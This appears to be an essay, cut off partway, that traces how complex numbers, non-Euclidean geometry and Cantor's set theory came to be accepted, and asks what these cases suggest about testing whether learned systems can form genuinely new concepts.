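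Mathematicians went on calculating with these numbers without agreeing on what they were. Leibniz called them "an amphibium between existence and non-existence", and for a time doubted that every root of x⁴ + a⁴ = 0 had the form c + d√−1. Leonhard Euler used them to work out what the logarithm of a negative number should be. In his 1770 algebra textbook, he still called them impossible because they are neither greater than, less than, nor equal to zero. But he added that they exist in the imagination and that we have a sufficient idea of them.

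A geometrical picture was hard to find. John Wallis tried to construct imaginary quantities geometrically in 1685, without much success. Caspar Wessel, a Norwegian surveyor working in Denmark, succeeded in an essay presented to the Danish academy in 1797. Wessel wanted to calculate with lines that have both a length and a direction. He added two lines by placing one at the end of the other. To multiply them, he multiplied their lengths and added their angles, measured from a fixed line of length 1.

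He then introduced a line ε of length 1 at 90° to the fixed line. By his rule, ε × ε has length 1 and an angle of 180°, which makes it −1. Wessel remarked briefly that ε is therefore √−1. Any line in the plane can be written as a + εb, and he proved from the geometry that

(a + εb)(c + εd) = (ac − bd) + ε(ad + bc)

Bombelli's rules give the same product. The picture also accounts for the two roots of x³ = 15x + 4 that his calculation left out. Turning a line by 120° before cubing it adds 360° to the cube's angle, which leaves the cube unchanged, so 2 + 11√−1 has three cube roots, spaced 120° apart. Adding each one to its mirror image across the fixed line gives the equation's three roots, 4, −2 − √3 and −2 + √3.

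Few people noticed Wessel's essay for almost a century. Jean Argand published a similar picture in Paris in 1806, at first anonymously. He looked for a quantity x that stands to 1 as −1 stands to x, and found it in a line at right angles to both 1 and −1, halfway between them in direction. *Argand and the early work on graphical representation* (Schubring, 2001) documents that his book also had little influence. Carl Friedrich Gauss described the plane in a letter in 1811 but did not publish a paper about it until 1831. In that paper, he introduced the term "complex numbers", represented those with whole-number parts as the corners of a grid of squares, and said that he wanted to give such numbers citizenship in mathematics.

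Historians disagree about how much the geometrical picture mattered. *From False Roots to Phasors* (2026) presents it as central to the acceptance of complex numbers in the nineteenth century, and *A Course of Algebra (PART I)* (2024) gives Gauss the decisive role. Andersen argues that most leading mathematicians regarded the picture as an illustration at best, because they wanted to base the subject on arithmetic. Augustin-Louis Cauchy is good evidence for her view. He made most of his major discoveries about functions of complex numbers while maintaining that an equation between them was only shorthand for two equations between real numbers, and he did not accept the geometrical interpretation until 1847. John Warren was still answering critics in his 1829 *Consideration of the Objections Raised against the Geometrical Representation*. They held that impossible roots merely show that a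 problem is impossible. The picture probably helped people accept complex numbers, but it came too late to explain why mathematicians had used them for so long.

William Rowan Hamilton, an Irish mathematician, gave an arithmetical account. In 1837 Hamilton, in *Theory of Conjugate Functions, or Algebraic Couples*, complained that it was hard to found a science on numbers that were neither positive, negative nor zero. He replaced them with pairs of ordinary numbers, and defined addition and multiplication as follows:

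(a, b) + (c, d) = (a + c, b + d)

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc)

A pair (a, 0) behaves like the ordinary number a. The pair (0, 1) takes the place of √−1, because (0, 1) × (0, 1) = (−1, 0). Every calculation with complex numbers thus becomes a calculation with ordinary numbers. This guarantees, as Bombelli could not, that complex numbers introduce no contradiction unless ordinary arithmetic already contains one.

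### Mechanical extension or a leap?

On one reading of this history, the old rules led almost mechanically to the new numbers. Bombelli multiplied out brackets as usual and replaced √−1 × √−1 with −1. Several people independently found the same plane. Hamilton came close to deriving the multiplication rule from general requirements. He at first left the product (0, 1) × (0, 1) open, and required that brackets multiply out as usual and that division by every pair except (0, 0) be possible. Many choices meet these requirements, and (−1, 0) is the simplest. (1, 0) does not, because it makes (1, 1) × (1, −1) equal (0, 0).

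But mathematicians could not keep all the old rules. For positive numbers, √a × √b = √(ab). Applied to −1, this rule gives √−1 × √−1 = √1 = 1, but by the definition of a square root the product must be −1, so they had to decide which rule to give up. Extending a number system also doesn't always work. Andersen describes how Hamilton spent years looking for a similar arithmetic of triples and failed. He succeeded with four numbers at a time, but only by giving up the rule that the order of multiplication makes no difference.

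The other reading is that the leap was deciding to treat √−1 as a number. Cardano had the formula and had correctly multiplied two complex numbers, yet he left the difficult cubics alone, so knowing the formula and the arithmetic was not enough. According to La Nave, in *Bombelli and L'Algebra*, Bombelli did not believe that square roots of negative numbers were numbers when he wrote his manuscript of 1550, but he did in his book of 1572. Andersen holds instead that in the book Bombelli thought of *più di meno* as a new operation on ordinary numbers, and points out that he called his method more "sophistical" than real. Apart from one quadratic equation, he used it only to reach real roots.

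Her reading makes it hard to use belief in a new kind of number as the test of a new concept. If she is right, Bombelli did not have that belief. Even Euler, who used complex numbers with great success, still called them impossible. Calculations with complex numbers were useful long before mathematicians agreed that they were numbers.

The difference between Bombelli and Cardano is easier to observe. Bombelli kept calculating where others had stopped, gave general rules for the forbidden expressions, and applied them to many examples. An experimenter could look for the same behaviour in a learned system, whether or not the system labels its new expression a number. Girard's theorem suggests a further test, because it uses complex roots to describe every polynomial equation, including those that had caused no trouble before. The test is whether the system also uses its new expression outside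 the problem that prompted it. A system that invented √−1 to fix one formula and then discarded it would fail this test.

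## Non-Euclidean geometry: an assumption given up

Bombelli's calculation with √−1 ended in the number 4, which even a sceptic could check. The first theorems of non-Euclidean geometry had no similar check. They contradicted Euclid, and the eighteenth-century mathematicians who proved them hoped to show that they were absurd.

### The parallel postulate

In the *Elements*, around 300 BC, Euclid built geometry on a short list of assumptions, including five postulates. The first is that one can draw a straight line from any point to any other. The fifth, the parallel postulate, is that if a straight line crosses two others and the inside angles on one side of it add up to less than two right angles (180°), the two lines will meet on that side when extended far enough. Parallel lines lie in the same plane and never meet. Given Euclid's other assumptions, the fifth postulate is equivalent to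 the claim that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point outside it.

Almost everyone believed the postulate, but many mathematicians thought it needed a proof. Proclus, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century, wanted to strike it from the postulates (translated in Heath, 1925, *The Thirteen Books of Euclid's Elements*). Euclid had proved the converse, that if two lines meet, the inside angles on that side add up to less than 180°, so the postulate looked like a theorem too. It also concerns what happens arbitrarily far away. Proclus pointed out that some curves approach a line for ever without reaching it, and asked why two straight lines could not do the same.

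Mathematicians in Greece, the Islamic world and Europe tried to prove the postulate, but they kept assuming something equivalent to it. Proclus assumed that the distance between parallel lines stays within a limit. John Wallis, in seventeenth-century England, assumed that every triangle can be scaled to any size without changing its shape. *Johann Heinrich Lambert's memoir Theorie der Parallellinien* (Papadopoulos and Théret, 2026) describes a 1763 dissertation in which Georg Klügel found an error in each of 28 attempts and suggested that no proof was possible. Attempts continued anyway. Heath mentions a bibliography with twenty large pages of titles on the postulate from 1607 to 1887.

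### Theorems proved in search of a contradiction

The Jesuit mathematician Gerolamo Saccheri tried to prove the parallel postulate by contradiction in *Euclid Vindicated from Every Blemish* (1733). He began with a four-sided figure in which two equal sides stand at right angles to the base. The two upper angles must be equal, and the parallel postulate implies that they are right angles. Saccheri supposed instead that they were obtuse (more than 90°) or acute (less than 90°), and looked for a contradiction in each case. Omar Khayyam had used the same figure to examine the right, obtuse and acute cases in the eleventh century.

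The obtuse case conflicts with Euclid's assumption that one can extend a straight line without limit, so Saccheri could rule it out. In the acute case he derived lines that approach each other for ever without meeting, and others that move apart on both sides of a common perpendicular, but he found no contradiction. He finally rejected this case as "repugnant to the nature of the straight line". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nineteenth Century Geometry* objects that this begs the question, because his idea of a straight line's nature came from Euclid.

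The mathematician Johann Heinrich Lambert, who knew Klügel's dissertation, went further in a memoir of 1766 that he did not intend to publish. He considered a quadrilateral with three right angles and asked whether the fourth was right, obtuse or acute. In the acute case, he proved that every triangle's angles add up to less than 180°, and that the shortfall, now called the defect, can serve as a measure of the triangle's area. A triangle's angles then determine the lengths of its sides. In Euclid's geometry a triangle with given angles can have any size, so people need a standard of length such as the metre, but under the acute hypothesis they could define a unit of length from angles alone. Lambert wrote that this consequence was attractive enough to make one wish the hypothesis were true. He kept trying to refute it, and Papadopoulos and Théret cannot tell from the text whether his last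 attempt convinced him.

Mathematicians now call the acute case hyperbolic geometry. They usually choose the unit of length that gives it a curvature of −1. (Curvature measures departure from Euclid's geometry, which has curvature 0, while a sphere of radius r has curvature 1/r².) With angles in radians, so that 180° is π, a triangle with angles α, β and γ then has the area

A = π − (α + β + γ)

For example, a triangle with angles of 45°, 45° and 60° has an angle sum of 150°, or 5π/6, so its area is π/6, about 0.52. The angles also determine the side lengths, which hyperbolic trigonometry gives as about 1.32, 1.15 and 1.15. No larger or smaller triangle has these angles, and no triangle has an area greater than π, however long its sides.

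The defect can measure area because, when a triangle is cut in two, the defects of the pieces add up to the defect of the whole, just as their areas do. A cut from a corner to the opposite side divides one angle between the two pieces and creates two new angles, which together make π. If the original angles add up to S, the angles of the two pieces add up to S + π. The two defects therefore add up to 2π − (S + π) = π − S, the defect of the original triangle.

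Similarly, a triangle on a sphere of radius r has area r²(α + β + γ − π). If r is √−1, then r² is −1 and this becomes the hyperbolic formula. Lambert saw the resemblance and wrote that one should almost conclude that the acute case holds on an imaginary sphere.

Much of hyperbolic geometry had been written down about a century before mathematicians accepted it as a geometry. Vincenzo De Risi, who edited Saccheri's book in 2014, calls Saccheri's work a genuine and well-structured system of hyperbolic geometry. He also warns against treating Saccheri as an unwitting innovator, since the book belongs to a long tradition of commentaries on Euclid and its aims were entirely traditional.

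### Bolyai, Lobachevsky and Gauss

In the 1820s, János Bolyai in Hungary and Nikolai Lobachevsky in Russia independently stopped trying to refute the acute case. They assumed that many lines through a point miss a given line and worked out the consequences in three dimensions, including formulas for the sides and angles of triangles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Geometry* credits them with the first fully mathematical descriptions of space in terms other than Euclid's.

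Saccheri had already found many of the theorems, but he took a strange theorem as a sign that the hypothesis was false. Lobachevsky took it as a possible fact about space, and tried to test it by adding up the angles of triangles formed by stars. His results were inconclusive. If space has curvature −1/R², a triangle's angles fall short of 180° by its area divided by R², in radians. If R is large enough, this shortfall is too small to measure even for a triangle of stars.

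Carl Friedrich Gauss had been working in the same direction since the 1790s but published nothing because he feared a scandal. Others worked out the mathematics but still believed Euclid's parallel postulate. Franz Taurinus, for example, derived the trigonometry of the new geometry from a sphere of imaginary radius, yet still tried to prove the postulate. In 1837, the year he replaced √−1 with pairs of ordinary numbers, Hamilton wrote that no "candid and intelligent person" could doubt the chief properties of parallel lines.

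Besides prejudice, mathematicians of the 1830s had sound reasons for their reservations about the new geometry, according to *Hyperbolic Geometry and Distance Functions on Discrete Groups* (2007). Nobody had found a contradiction in it, but that did not prove there was none. Lobachevsky argued that any contradiction in his geometry would produce one in Euclid's, because his formulas correspond to those for triangles on a sphere, with each side a replaced by a√−1. But his readers still had no surface or figure that they could identify as his plane.

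### Riemann's variable geometry

Bolyai and Lobachevsky developed an alternative to Euclid's geometry that kept the familiar notions of straight line and distance. In a lecture at Göttingen in 1854, Bernhard Riemann changed what counted as a geometry. He built on Gauss's discovery, published in 1828, that a surface's curvature can be calculated from distances measured within the surface. Rolling a sheet of paper into a cylinder changes none of these distances, so the cylinder is still flat in Gauss's sense. A sphere is curved, and surveyors who could never leave its surface could discover this by measuring distances on it.

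Riemann extended the idea to any number of dimensions. He started with a space in which n numbers fix the position of a point, and added a rule for the distance ds between neighbouring points. Different rules give different geometries. In two dimensions, let r be the distance from a chosen point and θ the direction. In modern notation, three of the possible rules are:

| Geometry | Curvature | Rule for distance | Circumference of a circle of radius 1 |
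|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere of radius 1 | 1 | ds² = dr² + (sin r)² dθ² | 5.29 |
| Euclidean plane | 0 | ds² = dr² + r² dθ² | 6.28 |
| Hyperbolic plane | −1 | ds² = dr² + (sinh r)² dθ² | 7.38 |

Here sinh r is (eʳ − e⁻ʳ)/2. The rule can also make the curvature vary from place to place, as in Einstein's later theory of gravity, and it does not require any surrounding Euclidean space. Fanelli calls this change turning background into object, and it let mathematicians ask which geometries a given space allows. Riemann called geometry's assumptions "hypotheses" because "axiom" then implied a truth, and he thought Euclid's might well fail at extremely small distances.

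### Beltrami's models

After Riemann died, his friend Richard Dedekind published the lecture. In 1868 the Italian mathematician Eugenio Beltrami used its approach to build concrete models of Lobachevsky's plane. One was the pseudosphere, a trumpet-shaped surface on which the shortest paths behave like Lobachevsky's straight lines. This model was not quite satisfactory because it represents only part of the plane, as *Did Lobachevsky Have A Model Of His "imaginary Geometry"?* (2010) explains.

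A disc can represent the whole of the new plane. The plane's points are the points inside a circle of radius 1, and its lines are the circle's chords, without their endpoints. Through any point in the disc not on a given chord, one can draw infinitely many chords that never cross the given one, so the parallel postulate is false in the disc.

Chords look too short to be lines, which should have no end, so the model also needs a new measure of distance. Suppose that a chord runs from A to B and passes first through P and then through Q. Felix Klein, a German mathematician who developed the model in 1871, used a logarithm to define the distance between P and Q. For curvature −1, it is

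d(P, Q) = ½ ln[(AQ × PB) / (AP × QB)]

where AQ, PB, AP and QB are ordinary lengths. By this measure, points that are ordinarily 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 from the centre are at distances of 0.55, 1.47 and 2.65. The distance grows without limit towards the edge, so a traveller inside the disc could never reach it. A similar redefinition takes care of angles.

The disc shows that hyperbolic geometry is free of contradictions if Euclid's is. This is a proof of relative consistency, like the one Hamilton's pairs gave for complex numbers. When "line" means a chord and "distance" means the new distance, every axiom of hyperbolic geometry becomes a theorem of Euclidean geometry, so a contradiction derived from those axioms would also be a contradiction in Euclid's geometry. *From Euclid to Riemann and Beyond* (2019) goes a step further, using coordinates to reduce the consistency of Euclid's geometry to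 that of the real numbers.

The disc also ended the search for a proof of the parallel postulate. Euclid's other assumptions all hold in the disc but the postulate does not, so it cannot follow from them. *A Survey of the Development of Geometry up to 1870* (2014) regards the models of Beltrami and Klein as the last step in making non-Euclidean geometry part of ordinary mathematics. The disc needs only circles, chords and logarithms. Lambert had all of these, but he did not think of letting "line" and "distance" mean something else.

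### Would a system without Euclid's prejudices do better?

In this history, mathematicians derived many results but rarely reinterpreted them, which makes non-Euclidean geometry an awkward test for a learned system. A model trained on everything in print by 1800 would have Saccheri's theorems in its data, along with his verdict that the hypothesis behind them is false. If it proved that a triangle's angles add up to less than 180° in the acute case, it would only have repeated what Saccheri and Lambert did. It would be better evidence of a new concept if the model stopped looking for a contradiction and either constructed something like Beltrami's disc or used the theorems to describe something.

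One could object that reinterpretation was hard only because people were attached to Euclid. Negating a postulate is indeed easy. A program without a bias toward Euclid could negate the parallel postulate at once and explore the consequences, and a proof assistant would check the resulting theorems as readily as Euclid's. A language model trained on old texts, however, might reproduce their bias toward Euclid.

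The program would still need a reason to keep exploring the acute case. Saccheri and Lambert proved theorem after theorem in it because they believed Euclid was right and wanted to find a contradiction. A program without that belief could keep or negate each of the five postulates, which gives 32 combinations, and would have to choose which ones to pursue.

Consistency alone could not decide this. Suppose we remove one line from the Euclidean plane's set of lines but keep its points. Two points on the removed line no longer have a straight line between them, so Euclid's first postulate is false. This system is as consistent as Euclid's, but mathematicians have no reason to study it.

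Usefulness elsewhere in mathematics is a better guide, but it can take a long time to appear. In the early 1880s, about 150 years after Saccheri's book, Henri Poincaré made hyperbolic geometry the natural setting for work on Riemann surfaces, which mathematicians use to study functions of complex numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lobachevsky's geometry would probably have remained an "odd curiosity" if it had not found a place in the main branches of nineteenth-century geometry. A program that relied on such uses would have to store many apparently pointless theories until the uses appeared.

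The formulas provided some evidence much earlier. Those of the acute case resemble those of the sphere, and changing one number, the curvature, turns one set into the other, with Euclid's geometry at zero. Deleting a line from the plane produces no comparable link. A program built to favour theories with such links to established ones, or one that had learned to do so from earlier successes, might therefore have picked out the acute case. It would still have had to give more weight to the resemblance than Lambert did, who noticed it in 1766 and went back to looking for a contradiction.

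## Set theory: infinite collections treated as objects

Hamilton's pairs and Beltrami's disc eventually showed that complex numbers and non-Euclidean geometry were as free of contradiction as the mathematics people already trusted. Set theory has no such guarantee. One early version was contradictory, and mathematicians repaired it because they did not want to give up what it had made possible.

A set is a collection considered as a single thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Early Development of Set Theory* (2007) argues that earlier notions of collections lacked "objecthood". In set theory, the set of all whole numbers is as much an object as the number 3, and mathematicians can operate on it in the same way. Richard Dedekind was already treating infinite sets as objects in 1871. Georg Cantor, a young mathematician at the University of Halle, came to infinite sets through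 a problem about waves.

### Counting past infinity

Cantor wanted to know whether two different trigonometric series, the sums of pure waves in Fourier analysis, could add up to the same function. If they could, a function would not contain a definite amount of each wave. In 1870 he proved that the series is unique if it converges at every point, meaning that its sum settles on a definite value there. In 1871 he showed that the series is still unique if it fails to converge at a finite number of points in each interval (A'rabi and Irani, 2015, *About Cantor Works on Trigonometric Series*).

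Cantor then allowed infinitely many exceptional points. His earlier argument worked for any exceptional point that had no others close by, so the remaining difficulty was where they clustered. A limit point of a set is a number that has other members of the set arbitrarily close to it. The set 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on has one limit point, 0. Cantor called the set of all limit points of a set P its derived set, P′.

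Applying the argument to the isolated exceptional points leaves only limit points to consider. Some of these may be isolated from each other, so applying the argument again leaves at most P″, the limit points of P′. For example, suppose P consists of all numbers 1/m + 1/n, where m and n are positive whole numbers. Then P′ consists of 0, 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, P″ contains only 0, and P‴ is empty. Cantor proved in 1872 that the series is unique whenever a finite number of such rounds leaves no points.

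Some sets never reach this point. The limit points of the fractions between 0 and 1 fill the whole interval, and taking limit points again changes nothing. Other sets shrink to nothing, but only after more than any finite number of rounds. One example lies in a sequence of shrinking intervals that approach 0. The first interval contains a set that one round empties, the second contains a set that takes two rounds, and so on. After any finite number of rounds, points remain in the later intervals, so 0 is still a limit point.

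Cantor defined P^(∞) as the set of points that belong to all of P′, P″, P‴ and so on. In this example it contains only 0, so its derived set, P^(∞+1), is empty. According to *Theological reasoning of Cantor's set theory* (2024), Cantor realised at this stage that he was investigating actually infinite numbers. But Dauben writes in *Georg Cantor and the Battle for Transfinite Set Theory* that Cantor was still calling the indexes only "infinite symbols" in the early 1880s.

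### More real numbers than whole numbers

Cantor's work on point sets also led him to ask how many real numbers there are. The real numbers are all those on an unbroken number line, including fractions and numbers such as √2 and π. He counted two sets as equal in size if their members can be paired one to one. By this rule, an infinite set can be the same size as a part of itself. Galileo had noticed that each whole number pairs with its square, although most whole numbers are not squares. Bernard Bolzano, in a book published in 1851, paired each point x between 0 and 5 with a point y between 0 and 12 by the rule 5y = 12x, but resisted the conclusion that there are equally many of each.

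A set is countable if someone could list its members as first, second, third and so on, without leaving any out. The fractions are countable. In November 1873 Cantor asked Dedekind in a letter whether the real numbers are too. Dedekind did not know, but he proved that the algebraic numbers are countable. These numbers, such as √2, are the solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients.

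In December Cantor proved that the real numbers are not countable. Given any list of them, he could choose intervals, each inside the last, that excluded the listed numbers one by one. Any number lying in all the intervals was therefore missing from the list.

Cantor published both theorems in 1874 under his name alone. Quanta Magazine's *The Man Who Stole Infinity* reports the rediscovery of Dedekind's letter of 30 November 1873, which contains the proof about algebraic numbers. Cantor also used a version of his own proof about the real numbers that Dedekind had simplified. The founding paper of set theory came out of an exchange between two mathematicians, so it is a high standard for one model working alone.

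The two theorems together imply that some real numbers are not algebraic. Joseph Liouville had already proved this by other means in 1851, according to MacTutor's *Georg Ferdinand Ludwig Philipp Cantor*. Comparing infinite sets also showed mathematicians something new, that in a certain sense almost all real numbers are not algebraic.

Cantor, in *On an elementary question in set theory*, gave a much simpler proof in 1891, now called the diagonal argument. It concerns endless sequences of two symbols, for which he used m and w. With 0 and 1 instead, it goes as follows:

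1. Suppose that someone offers a list E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, and claims that it contains every endless sequence of 0s and 1s.
2. Take the first digit of E₁, the second digit of E₂, the third digit of E₃, and so on down the diagonal.
3. Change every 0 to 1 and every 1 to 0. The result is a new sequence, E₀.
4. E₀ differs from E₁ in the first place, from E₂ in the second, and from every other sequence on the list in at least one place. It is therefore not on the list.

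| Sequence | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit | 5th digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| E₂ | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E₃ | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| E₄ | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 |
| E₅ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| E₀ (new) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Adding E₀ to the list does not complete it, because the same steps then produce another missing sequence. If we read each sequence as a decimal, such as 0.01101…, different sequences give different real numbers, so nobody can list all the real numbers either.

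The argument works for any set L, finite or infinite. Suppose each member x of L is paired with a subset S(x) of L. Let D be the set of every x that does not belong to its own S(x). D differs from each S(x) in whether it contains x, so no member of L is paired with D. Every set therefore has more subsets than members, so there is no largest size of infinity.

### An index becomes a number

In 1883 Cantor began treating his infinite symbols as numbers. *Cantor's Grundlagen* (Martin, 2019) sets out the two principles that generate these numbers. The first principle gives every number an immediate successor. The second gives any definite succession of numbers with no greatest member a new number that comes next after all of them. The second principle therefore gives a number ω (omega) after all the finite numbers. The first then gives ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and the second gives ω + ω after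 those. Cantor accepted that there is no greatest finite number, but saw "nothing offensive in thinking of a new number which we shall call ω".

These transfinite numbers also describe ways of putting things in order, a meaning that does not depend on derived sets. The whole numbers in their usual order have the type ω. Moving 1 to the end gives 2, 3, 4, …, 1, which has the type ω + 1 because one item comes after an endless list. All the even numbers followed by all the odd numbers have the type ω + ω.

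Adding two transfinite numbers means placing one ordered list after another. Putting an extra item before an endless list leaves the same kind of order, so 1 + ω = ω, but putting it after the list creates a different order, so ω + 1 is different from ω. Cantor used this to answer an objection from Aristotle and his medieval followers that an infinite number would "annihilate" any finite number added to it. He replied that his critics had assumed that infinite numbers must obey all the rules of finite ones (Dauben, 1979, *Georg Cantor*). Cantor's numbers obey some of these rules and break others, much as √−1 does.

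Cantor put the new numbers to use, though most of his contemporaries considered them idle speculation. The set of all transfinite numbers with only countably many predecessors is uncountable, and Cantor proved that its size is the next one up from that of the whole numbers. He could now ask whether the real numbers have this size, a question that could not be stated before. He never found the answer, and later work showed that it cannot be derived from the standard axioms of set theory.

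Cantor also used the transfinite numbers to complete his work on point sets. A closed set of real numbers is one that contains all its limit points. Cantor and Ivar Bendixson showed that any closed set can be divided into a countable part and a part that equals its own derived set. The division is found by taking derived sets repeatedly, for a transfinite number of steps if necessary.

Dauben reports that Cantor had always believed that nobody could treat a completed infinity consistently, and that he overcame this "prejudice" because he could not develop his mathematics without completed infinities. Yet when some of his contemporaries proposed infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction, Cantor claimed to have proved them impossible. Dauben points out that his proof assumed a property that infinitesimals by definition lack, a mistake similar to Saccheri's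 when he dismissed the acute case by appealing to the nature of the straight line. Making one conceptual advance is therefore weak evidence of being ready for another.

### Kronecker, Russell and Zermelo

Leopold Kronecker, who had taught Cantor in Berlin, held that mathematics should rest on the whole numbers alone. When Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that π is not algebraic, Kronecker asked what value the result could have, since he believed irrational numbers did not exist. He was also an editor of the journal that published Cantor's 1874 paper, which is probably why the paper's title mentions only the algebraic numbers. Kronecker later delayed another of Cantor's papers and called him a "corrupter of youth". Dauben warns that colourful accounts of this feud obscure the serious intellectual concerns of Cantor's opponents. Even Karl Weierstrass, who had urged Cantor to publish,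 objected in 1874 to distinguishing sizes of infinity. He had seen the proof, but it could not persuade him because he doubted that comparing the sizes of infinite sets made sense.

The doubters turned out to have a point. The logician Gottlob Frege had tried to derive arithmetic from logic, using a principle by which every property determines a set, namely the set of all things that have the property. In 1902 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote to him that this leads to a contradiction. Most sets are not members of themselves: the set of whole numbers, for example, is not a whole number. By Frege's principle, there should be a set R of all the sets that are not members of themselves:

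R = {x : x ∉ x}

If R is a member of itself, it fails the condition for belonging to R, so it is not a member. If R is not a member of itself, it meets the condition, so it is a member. Russell had found R by studying Cantor's theorem about subsets, and R has the same construction as D above. Frege's second volume was about to come out, so he added an appendix, which he began by remarking that "hardly anything more unwelcome can befall a scientific writer".

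Scholars disagree about whether the paradox refuted Cantor as well as Frege. Dauben writes that it suggested something was fundamentally wrong with Cantor's definition of a set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Cantor never accepted Frege's principle. Cantor had found a related paradox. If all the transfinite numbers formed a set, their order would have a number, which would have to be greater than itself. He concluded that they form an "inconsistent multiplicity" rather than a set. But he had no criterion for telling the two apart, and in the 1890s he published remarks that treated one inconsistent multiplicity as a set. So his theory also needed repair, even if he had not made Frege's mistake.

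Ernst Zermelo, who had discovered Russell's paradox independently, published a repair in 1908. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zermelo’s Axiomatization of Set Theory* (2013) quotes his aim, which was to restrict the principles enough to exclude contradictions while keeping everything valuable in the theory. He had seven axioms:

- **Extensionality:** sets with the same members are the same set.
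- **Elementary sets:** there is an empty set, ∅, and for any objects a and b there are sets {a} and {a, b}.
- **Separation:** within any existing set, the members that have a given definite property form a set.
- **Power set:** all the subsets of a set together form a set.
- **Union:** the members of a set's members form a set.
- **Choice:** given a set of non-empty sets that do not overlap, there is a set containing exactly one member of each.
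- **Infinity:** there is a set that contains ∅, {∅}, {{∅}} and so on without end.

Separation replaces Frege's principle. A property no longer determines a set by itself, but only picks out members of a set that already exists. From any set M, we can form the set M₀ of members of M that are not members of themselves. If M₀ belonged to M, Russell's contradiction would follow, so M₀ does not belong to M. Russell's reasoning now proves that no set contains everything.

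Zermelo admitted that he could not prove his axioms consistent. He could only show that the known paradoxes no longer arose. Later mathematicians added the axiom of Replacement, which allows larger sets. The resulting standard theory is called ZF, or ZFC when it includes the axiom of Choice.

### Strength that no definition supplies

Finite sets add nothing to the arithmetic of whole numbers, because numbers can stand for them. Wilhelm Ackermann's encoding turns every statement about finite sets into a statement about binary digits. Each number stands for the set of places where its binary form has a 1, counting from the right and starting at 0. For example, 11 is 1011 in binary, so it stands for {0, 1, 3}. The members 0, 1 and 3 also stand for sets, and 0 stands for the empty set.

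Enayat (2025) explains in *The Mostowski Bridge* that Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, has a common definitional extension with a version of ZF that denies the axiom of infinity and adds one technical axiom. The two are in effect the same theory in different vocabularies.

The axiom of infinity ends this equivalence. With it, the whole numbers form a set, and we can prove that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are all true of that set. Contradictory axioms cannot all be true of anything, so set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The statement that it is consistent is only about finite strings of symbols, which whole numbers can encode. Adding infinite sets therefore makes a statement in the old vocabulary provable, which a definition such as the colouring of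 the chessboard can never do. Gödel's theorem also means that we cannot translate set theory into Peano arithmetic as Hamilton translated complex numbers into pairs, because set theory could then prove its own consistency.

The power set axiom adds further strength. *What is the theory ZFC without power set?* (2011) describes models (structures in which the remaining axioms hold) where every set of real numbers is countable. The diagonal argument still works in such a model, but it proves that the real numbers do not form a set. Zermelo's uncountable sets come from Infinity and Power Set together.

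Sets of this size matter even for questions about sequences of whole numbers. In one kind of game, two players take turns choosing whole numbers forever, and a rule fixed in advance decides which endless sequences win for the first player. Donald Martin proved that one of the players has a winning strategy whenever the rule belongs to a very broad class called Borel. As *Long Borel Games* (2019) explains, Harvey Friedman had already shown that any proof of this must repeatedly take the set of all subsets, through arbitrarily large countable transfinite numbers of steps. Zermelo's axioms of 1908 are too weak for this. *The Limits of Determinacy in Higher-Order Arithmetic* (2024) lists both Replacement and Power Set among the axioms the proof needs.

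A program that only derived theorems from Peano arithmetic would therefore never reach set theory. It would have to adopt a new axiom, which it could write in one line, but it could not use the old axioms to rule out a contradiction in the new system. Mathematicians came to trust the axiom of infinity because it was useful and because decades of work with Zermelo's system produced no contradiction.

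### The three cases compared

In 1910 David Hilbert wrote that set theory influenced every branch of mathematics. Some mathematicians still rejected it, but it had won wide acceptance much faster than complex numbers or non-Euclidean geometry.

| | Complex numbers | Non-Euclidean geometry | Set theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Cardano's formula fails for cubics that have real roots | Nobody can prove the parallel postulate | Some sets of exceptional points outlast every finite number of rounds |
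| Material already available | The formula, the rules of algebra, a known root | Saccheri's and Lambert's theorems, the formulas for a sphere | Limit points, one-to-one pairing, infinite sets of fractions |
| Decisive step | Calculating with √−1 by general rules | Treating the acute case as a geometry, then reinterpreting "line" and "distance" | Treating infinite sets as objects and infinite indexes as numbers |
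| What made it checkable | The real roots at once, and Hamilton's pairs later | Beltrami's and Klein's models | Step-by-step proofs, agreement with Liouville's result, and later Zermelo's axioms |
| Time to acceptance | About 260 years from Bombelli to Gauss and Hamilton | About 135 years from Saccheri to Beltrami | About 35 years from Cantor's 1874 paper |

In all three cases, mathematicians already had most of the material they needed, but had to give up a rule that had always held: that no number has a negative square, that a line has only one parallel through a given point, or that a whole is larger than any of its parts. They worked with the new objects for years before anyone could show that this was safe. The rules for these objects were definite enough for other people to use, and the objects proved useful well beyond the original problem. Someone testing a learned system could reasonably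 look for the same features.

Requiring the features that varied between these cases would be less reasonable. Bombelli could check his results immediately, but Lobachevsky could not. Cantor came to believe firmly in his new numbers, while Bombelli may not have regarded √−1 as a number, and Saccheri proved his theorems hoping to refute them. Only set theory required mathematicians to accept axioms stronger than any they already trusted.

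## Arguments that a learned system cannot go beyond its concepts

Bombelli, Riemann and Cantor formed concepts that nobody could have taught them. There are several arguments that learned systems cannot do the same. Some apply to every learner, so if they ruled out new concepts altogether, they would rule out Bombelli's too. Others are based on something that people have and language models lack, such as a body or a memory that keeps changing. These depend on facts about AI systems, some of which have changed since the arguments appeared.

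### Fodor: learners only choose among hypotheses

From 1975 onwards, the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a truly new concept. Deigan (2021), in *Don’t Trust Fodor’s Guide in Monte Carlo*, sets out the reasoning step by step. In slightly simplified form, it goes:

1. Learning a concept means testing hypotheses about it against experience.
2. To test a hypothesis, a learner has to be able to think it.
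3. A learner who can think a hypothesis about a concept already has the concept.
4. The learner therefore has the concept before the test begins, and cannot acquire it through the test.

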